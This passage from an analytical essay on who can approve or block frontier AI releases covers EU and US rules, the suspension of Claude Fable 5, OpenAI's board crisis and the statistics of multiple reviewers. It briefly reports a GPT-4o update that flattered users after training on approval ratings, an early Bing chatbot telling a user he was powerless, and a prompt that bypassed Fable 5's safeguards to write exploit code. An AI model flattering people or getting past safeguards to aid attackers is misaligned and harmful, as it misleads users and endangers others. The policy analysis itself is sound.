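The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September reflects this reluctance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Only people within the company can act on the faults that the outsider finds. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord does not set a common method of testing.

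### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Under the Code, a company divides responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public, into four roles:

1. *Oversight* belongs to a supervisory body, such as a board committee.
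2. *Ownership* belongs to the executives who manage the risk.
3. *Support and monitoring* belongs to someone such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products.
4. *Assurance* belongs to someone such as an internal auditor, who checks that the rest works.

The company explains this division to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can find out who is responsible even if the public cannot. The Code also expects outside evaluators to test a model, with exceptions, such as when the company can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. It does not require a company to get anyone's permission before a release.

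Since August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can block or reverse a release, but a developer does not need its approval beforehand. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

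Just Security criticises the Act for giving little detail on how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A regulator that wanted to halt a release might therefore have to argue about the standard as well as the evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. They must also describe their internal governance, though they do not have to name the person who approves a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach, and neither law lets a regulator halt a release.

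| Rule | Must someone be responsible for the decision? | Independent check | Outside power to stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes: four roles, which the company explains to the regulator | Usually, under the Code | Yes, but no prior approval | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No named decision-maker | Not compulsory | No | $1 million per violation |
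| New York's RAISE Act | No named decision-maker | Not compulsory | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | A board committee oversees the controls | Yes: an outside auditor or evaluator | No | None |

A $1 million penalty is a very small deterrent. If a release would earn a company $5 billion, the penalty is 0.02% of the gain. It may matter more that a developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework. If a company's framework promised that two named officers would approve every release, the company would have a legal duty to keep that promise, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

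Several proposals would give the government power to stop a release. Just Security's proposal would let regulators pause a model before its general release if it crosses a defined threshold of harm, but would not restrict training or internal use. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares advanced models to aircraft and calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

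The chief executive of a leading developer wants the government to be able to block his own company's releases. When he published the June essay, his company had been working with US officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

### Voluntary review in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, which Amodei welcomed as a modest step towards a larger government role.

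The White House met with the leading AI companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the government did not publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Their complaint is reasonable, since a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing what it covers. The public also cannot tell whether a reviewed model met a demanding standard or a weak one.

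The review is legally voluntary, but by August every developer had seen the same government take a model off the market, and few would have felt entirely free to decline.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, after the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test its safeguards. Government officials then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around those safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

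The order to cut off foreign nationals followed in a letter on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

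Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the process. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models if the process was set out in statute and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

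The suspension ended in stages:

- On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his side had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It is unclear from public accounts whether Lutnick, the White House or another official made the original decision.

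The danger seems to have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But it also reports that the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the order, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

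A defender of the order could fairly argue that officials had to act before they knew all this. A model that can help attackers break into computer systems may do a lot of damage in a week, and the government could restore access later. That supports a halt of a few days, but it does not explain why the order lasted 18 days when other models could reproduce the finding, or why it applied to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

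### An outside veto as a single point of failure

The case shows how an outside veto can itself become a single point of failure. One department's letter was enough to remove a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Voluntary testing, whether for three weeks or three months, would not have protected the company, because the same government could disregard the result. The company had no published standard to meet and no announced route of appeal, so it had to negotiate. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

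A government could also use a veto to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor, and a company that fears this may become reluctant to criticise the government. Amodei's proposal therefore includes protection against political favouritism. Just Security had noted in the spring that the administration was openly at odds with Anthropic. The public record does not prove that the quarrel influenced the order, but without published reasons nobody can rule it out.

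A halt can also do harm. The selected organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. When the order came, they lost their best tool, while attackers could still use other models. Refusal is therefore not automatically the cautious choice when a model protects people as well as endangering them.

The opposite failure may be just as likely. An official who regards the danger as a hoax probably won't stop a release over it, and a regulator can hesitate even if it takes the danger seriously. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its broad powers over the bank but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An outside veto could even make a bad release more likely if companies relied on it and relaxed their own checks.

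Good rules could reduce most of these problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of every override. Under such rules, one official could have halted Fable 5 on the Friday evening, but would have had to persuade other people within days, using evidence that Anthropic could answer. Someone would have asked at once whether weaker models could do the same thing.

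The law should also specify what happens if the regulator does not reply within, say, 30 days of a developer submitting a model. For a hosted model, it seems sensible to let the release go ahead, since the company can still withdraw it. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the developer should have to wait for an answer. A single rule for both would either let an overworked office block ordinary products or let dangerous weights out by default.

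Another way to avoid a single outside gatekeeper is to divide final authority. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts strong controls on the release of the most capable models, but wants the organisation that uses a model to decide what the model may do there. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and its legal duties, and must answer for a wrong prescription. Wang warns that a developer with the final say over such actions would have "authority without consequence". This is convincing for hospitals and banks, although Wang has designed a system for this kind of control and so has a stake in it. Wang's argument does little to address catastrophic misuse, where the user who decides is the attacker and the victims had no part in the decision.

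### Publishing the weights so that nobody is the gatekeeper

Some people draw the much more radical conclusion that nobody should be able to refuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither its chief executive nor a government can cut people off. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The events of June 2026 support part of this argument. A business that relied on Fable 5 lost it within hours, whereas one running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected. For users outside the United States, the order was a reminder that they depend on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of a company.

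Openness may also improve safety, because many more people can examine a published model and find its faults. Supporters can add that a secret model held by one company or state is also dangerous, since nobody else has anything comparable to defend themselves with.

Companies that publish have more mixed motives. Alongside the ideals, Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* lists commercial reasons such as making a competitor's product cheap or increasing demand for the publisher's other services. A company's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that it believes the argument about gatekeepers, though its commercial motives don't make that argument wrong.

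The main reply is that a developer cannot recall published weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards at little cost, and users can weaken them by accident while adapting the model to a new task.

Publication also has a gatekeeper, because the developer makes one decision for everyone. The more developers there are, the more the outcome depends on the least careful, because once one publishes, the others' refusals achieve very little. Suppose ten companies each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

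Publishing a model also spreads power less widely than supporters hope, since few people have the hardware to run the largest models. The developer can still keep its next model to itself, so users who built their businesses on the published one may still depend on the developer.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends a middle course, in which a developer may publish a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download, and public safety institutes would help set the thresholds for the rest. This brings back a gatekeeper, but its task would be much narrower than the Commerce Department's was in June 2026. It would decide only whether a few of the most capable models may leave their developers' control for good, and if it refused one by mistake, people could still use that model through the developer.

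## Whether formal authority holds under pressure

All four views depend on somebody refusing when it is hard to refuse. Investors may want the launch, staff may side with the executive who planned it, and the executive may have a persuasive reason to treat this case as an exception. Past attempts to use a power to refuse, or to get around one, are the best guide to how people behave under this pressure.

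Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Directors and executives testified under oath, but few were neutral. Musk owns a competitor, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs another. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about the charity's purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right about particular safety reviews.

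### The safety board that Microsoft went around

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied most of its early computing power. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to review any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold before the model was first released or used in a product. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that staff from both companies prepared detailed records for the board of how they had measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then carried out a second review of the product. The company wrote that the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

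In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on some users of its search engine, Bing, in India without their knowledge, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The joint board had not approved the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but later confirmed that they did.

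Microsoft's paper may still have been accurate, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its official launch in March 2023, months after the Indian test. But readers could not have told from the paper that Microsoft had once skipped the process it described.

Microsoft may have missed an early warning from the test. Fortune (2023) reported that months before the new Bing launched in February 2023, an earlier version of its chatbot told an Indian user named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless". It is unclear whether that version ran on GPT-4. When the launched chatbot unsettled an American journalist in a similar way, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Some faults do appear only when many people use a model, which is a reason to ask the safety board to approve a small public trial and to have somebody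 read the resulting complaints.

The rule required the joint board's approval before the test. Microsoft went ahead without it because it could run the model on its own servers, and no technical barrier prevented it from doing so without the board's approval. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft also went ahead with the main launch after OpenAI warned of the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI could have treated the Indian test as a serious breach of the agreement, but that would have meant a conflict with the company that paid for its research and owned the computers it used.

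Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell the directors, though his silence was innocent if he didn't know about it. Either way, the director Tasha McCauley heard of it only informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

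### What the directors heard about safety reviews

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If this is right, the safety board did its job by withholding approval from the other two, but the directors were vulnerable because they learned the result from Altman, the chief executive, who had an interest in the launch. A company can easily fix this weakness by having the safety board send its decisions straight to the directors.

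The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is harder to resolve. OpenAI announced the model, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth.

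Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made a similar allegation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. He claimed that Altman had misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that the story had come from Murati, so he was not an independent second witness. He had never asked Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

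Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and put it to an expert witness that Altman had released the model without a safety review. The expert, David Schizer, replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The local news site Piedmont Exedra explained that Schizer's role was to give an opinion on facts Molo still had to prove. So there is sworn, first-hand evidence that Altman told Murati something she believes was false, but much less evidence that GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's approval or that it launched without any review.

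Even the least damaging version of events is worrying, because the chief technology officer apparently had to rely on the chief executive's word for what the company's lawyers thought. A written opinion from Kwon, sent to both of them and the safety board, would have prevented the dispute.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had the undisputed right to dismiss its chief executive. Investors had no vote. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Toner, an AI policy researcher; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

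Sutskever testified that he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Several directors then left, which changed the majority. Sutskever wrote his memo at the independent directors' request and sent it to them by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

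| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Four of the six directors dismiss Altman, stating that he was not "consistently candid" with them, and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns. Murati becomes interim chief executive. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return. By Sutskever's account, the other directors are open to merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. The talks end almost at once. |
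| Sunday 19 November | Murati tries to bring Altman back. The directors replace her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft. |
| Monday 20 November | Most of the staff threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signs their letter. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their seats, and D'Angelo stays. |

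More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The directors could remove Altman but had no way to make employees work for his replacement, and OpenAI was worth very little without its staff.

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. An engineer who resigned alone would have given up a job and probably a valuable stake in OpenAI. Each person risked far less if 700 left together for a company that already had the computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology. Many also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Many employees were no doubt sincerely loyal to Altman, but the staff also had financial reasons to support him.

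The board had not prepared for the employees' reaction. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. The directors also gave employees little reason to set aside their loyalty to Altman, since the public statement about his candour contained no examples. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

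Most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo had come from Murati, so the directors badly needed her support. Instead, she became one of the people working hardest for Altman's return. In her testimony she criticised his honesty but also described a catastrophic risk that OpenAI would fall apart. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, which draws on Forbes, reports that she feared researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or xAI, and rallied them around OpenAI's largest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce, to keep them together. 凤凰网 quoted Toner as saying that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. A witness can reasonably believe both that a chief executive misled people and that removing him would destroy the company, so a board that relies on such a witness should first find out what she will do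 if it acts.

The directors could still have refused to give in. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this could be consistent with the mission. Her logic was sound for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company. But the staff were about to take their knowledge to Microsoft, so letting OpenAI collapse would probably have moved the same research into a larger business with no nonprofit board above it.

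The new board hired outside lawyers to investigate. As Stokel-Walker recounts, they found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. The company has not published the full report.

This finding can be reconciled with the directors' testimony. They don't seem to have acted out of fear of a particular model, but their distrust was partly about the information they received on safety reviews. A board can't oversee any release, dangerous or not, if it can't believe what its chief executive says about which enhancements have been approved.

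The crisis is weaker evidence against a veto over releases than against oversight that works only by replacing people. Dismissing a popular chief executive is one of the most drastic things a board can do, and it threatened every employee's job and shares. Refusing one release leaves the executive in place and the staff employed, so far fewer people have a reason to revolt. In most cases Anthropic's trust can act only by replacing people, so it would have to risk the whole company to stop a single model.

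The events of November 2023 also complicate the argument for the third view. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar value leaders' need for other people's cooperation, because those people can refuse. The staff did refuse, but they used that power to get the chief executive reinstated after the board fired him.

The outcome may also have discouraged later directors from removing a chief executive, since three of the four who voted against Altman lost their seats within a week. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience.

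### Two delays that met no resistance

Ten months later, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) got a more modest power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the SSC could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee.

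Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring and criticises much of the committee's work, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

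This is the best public evidence that an oversight body at a leading developer can slow a release without a crisis, but it lacks nearly all the details needed to judge how strong the committee is. In his published remarks, Kolter does not identify the two models or explain what was wrong with them. It is not known how long the delays lasted, whether OpenAI changed anything in the meantime, or whether the requests came before the October 2025 agreements strengthened the committee's position. It is also unclear what would have happened if management had refused a request.

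The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee enough to accept even expensive delays. It could also mean that the committee has so far asked only for delays that cost little, perhaps because its members sensed what management would accept. Kolter's description would fit a week's postponement of a minor model as well as a two-month halt to the company's most important product.

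Kolter's evidence of an active committee helped OpenAI's defence against Musk's argument that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business. But Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's own records would show whether the two requests existed, so he is unlikely to have invented them.

Another witness, Bret Taylor, gave a less reassuring impression. Taylor chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". In fairness, the question was about research. But a committee that wanted to block an important launch would need the chair's support, and it would help if he saw safety as part of the nonprofit's work.

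OpenAI could clear up much of this at little risk. Six months after each delay, when the commercial sensitivity has mostly gone, it could publish the model's name, the length of the delay, the committee's concern and what the company did about it.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

Pressure does not always come from an executive or an investor. In April 2025 it came from favourable test results.

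When OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, it followed its usual practice of running automated tests, having experienced staff talk to the new version, and then letting a small share of users try it. The staff gave their impressions but had no power to block a launch. According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, the automated results were good and the users in the trial seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

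The new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted that launching the update had been a mistake.

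The good numbers were misleading because of what engineers call a common-cause failure. In training the update, OpenAI had used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. The trial then measured whether users liked the result, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well because of that flaw. The automated tests could not correct this, since none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers judged the model in a different way, and their role was advisory.

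OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the other results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits these rules, although it is not publicly known whether they played any part.

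A tester's unease should not always stop a launch, because people who spend all day looking for faults will feel uneasy about many models, and most of these feelings may not reflect a real problem. A better rule would give a vague objection a small, definite effect, such as a three-day delay if two testers independently report that something is wrong. Other staff could use the delay to try to turn the testers' impression into a test. Three days would probably have been enough in April 2025, because OpenAI needed only the weekend to see the problem once the update was public.

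The company was also lucky that it had not published the weights on the Friday, because the same weak warning would then have been its last chance to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also remove a constraint lawfully, before anyone has to obey it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, on 24 February 2026. The people with the authority to change the policy did so, as far as is publicly known, without breaking a rule or overruling anyone who objected.

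Besides the ambiguous test results, Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow. It had also concluded that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for instance, had said that its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If that was right, the old policy could have required Anthropic to stop for years while its competitors continued.

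Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. This deserves some credit, because withdrawing a promise publicly is more honest than keeping its wording but making it meaningless just before a launch.

An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than tying the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song but expected it to change his mind about avoiding the rocks, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

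Critics can use the same story against the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that a pause would be expensive. A promise to pause is useful mainly when others are racing ahead, because a company with no competitors would find it easy to stop. If the promise lapses as soon as competition intensifies, it is of little use to the public. This strengthens thezvi's objection that Anthropic can change its policy at any time. The change also makes the next promise less valuable, since regulators and other developers will wonder how long it will last.

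Whether the critics are right depends partly on what a pause by one company achieves. If five developers are about equally advanced and one stops, the danger from the other four remains, and the company that stopped gradually loses its influence over the industry. If one developer is a year ahead, its pause could delay the most dangerous models by up to a year. A promise to pause only when the company has such a lead is therefore easier to defend than an unconditional one. Anthropic's current policy keeps a commitment of this kind, though Anthropic itself judges whether it applies.

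Anthropic credits the old promise with pushing staff to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, which were ready when the company activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The policy now relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them but does not treat them as binding.

Anthropic's pauses in training and releases later in 2026 count against the more pessimistic predictions, because the company made them without the old rule, showing that a company can be willing to stop when no policy forces it to. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume without breaking its word. A future chief executive who disagreed with Amodei about the danger would be constrained by one fewer rule.

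### Refusals that the public never hears about

These cases are a poor sample of how often refusals succeed, because the public learns about refusals mostly when somebody resigns, sues or talks to a journalist, and a successful refusal rarely leads to any of these. If a safety team tells a product manager in March that a model is not ready, and the manager agrees and launches it in May, there is nothing to report. Kolter's two delays became public only because Musk took OpenAI to court.

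Suppose the safety bodies at several companies tried to stop 24 bad releases and succeeded 20 times. If the public heard about three of the four failures but only two of the successes, it would look as if refusals usually fail, even though five out of six had held.

Companies hide failures too. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that it had used GPT-4 in the Indian test. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, about the dismissal of three safety researchers, Nolan (2026) observes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Nobody outside the companies knows how many successes or failures are missing, so it would be wrong to calculate a success rate from the known cases or to assume that the hidden ones are mostly successes.

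The known cases are more useful for showing how a refusal can fail than how often. A single example is enough to show that a partner with its own copy of a model can skip a joint review, or that directors may have to rely on the chief executive to tell them what a safety board decided. These are design faults, which a company can correct without knowing how common they are.

There is no public example of an oversight body stopping a release that the company badly needed and its chief executive was determined to make. Among the refusals that held, Kolter's committee asked for delays rather than cancellations, and OpenAI had another model to sell when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's pauses cost more, but its chief executive announced and defended them. The SSC may have stopped such a release in one of its two unexplained delays, which is a good reason for OpenAI to say what they were.

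## Whether more approvers make mistakes rarer

Requiring several approvers may protect against one who gives in to pressure or misreads a test report. How much this helps depends on how many of them have to agree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of three reviewers

Suppose three people review every proposed release, and each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous one. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If all three must approve, the chance that a dangerous model gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If any two approvals are enough, the chance is 0.028, which is 0.027 for exactly two mistakes plus 0.001 for three. If one approval is enough, the model is blocked only when all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729, so the chance that it gets through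 is 0.271.

Reviewers also refuse safe models. If each does so 10% of the time, the same figures appear in reverse:

| Approvals needed | Dangerous releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Even if most of these refusals only cause delays, staff who see reviewers wrongly hold up more than a quarter of safe releases will look for ways around the review process.

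Engineers often multiply probabilities like this. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that US regulators expect each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can run a test that long, so manufacturers fit duplicate parts and multiply their failure rates, a method that works only if the parts fail independently.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

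Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three. All three then miss the problem together in 2% of dangerous cases, and each reviewer misses about 8.2% of the rest. If those remaining misses are independent, the chance that all three approve a dangerous case is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 0.0205. That is roughly twenty times the 0.001 chance if all their misses were independent.

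Adding more reviewers hardly changes this. The next table assumes that all of them must approve and that their wrongful refusals remain independent.

| Reviewers | Dangerous releases approved, independent errors | Dangerous releases approved, a fifth of misses shared | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 34.4% |
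| 10 | Almost 0 | 2.00% | 65.1% |

The second reviewer is clearly worth having and the third helps a little, but later ones do almost nothing except block safe models. Reducing the proportion of misses that are shared from a fifth to a tenth would cut the share of dangerous models that get past three reviewers to about 1.1%, which no number of extra reviewers could achieve. Shared mistakes also weaken the case for unanimity. A two-out-of-three rule lets through 28 times as many dangerous models as a unanimous rule when errors are independent, but less than twice as many (3.9% against 2.05%) when a fifth of misses are shared.

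The figure of a fifth is only an illustration, but it is easy to think of reasons why reviewers might make the same mistake. All three may rely on the same test report, so none of them will know about an ability that the testers failed to find. They may have the same manager, who has already promised a customer a release date, or they may all get the report the evening before the launch. They may also ask the same AI assistant to summarise the report, and all miss a worrying result that the summary leaves out.

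Downer's examples from engineering are just as mundane. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup had already failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, several engines failed on one flight because the same maintenance staff had left the seals out of all three engines.

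A shared cause of error can even make additional approvals less reassuring. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests used in cryptography, and the same reasoning applies to releases. Suppose 5% of proposed models are dangerous, reviewers err 10% of the time in either direction, and there is a 1% chance that the review has broken down and everybody approves everything. If three reviewers all approve a model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.08%. If twenty all approve it, the chance rises to about 0.4%. Twenty independent reviewers would all approve a safe model only 12% of the time, so unanimity among twenty suggests that they may not have properly reviewed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule under which the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, because a unanimous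 court had stopped looking for a defence.

### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

The best-known case against relying on extra people is *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

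An added component can make the others fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four, it is 3.9%, because the extra engines nearly rule out a total loss of power but double the number of engines that can explode. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with far more reliable engines, when it gave the 777 two engines. In an AI company, each new reviewer who needs access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it and another account that an intruder could steal.

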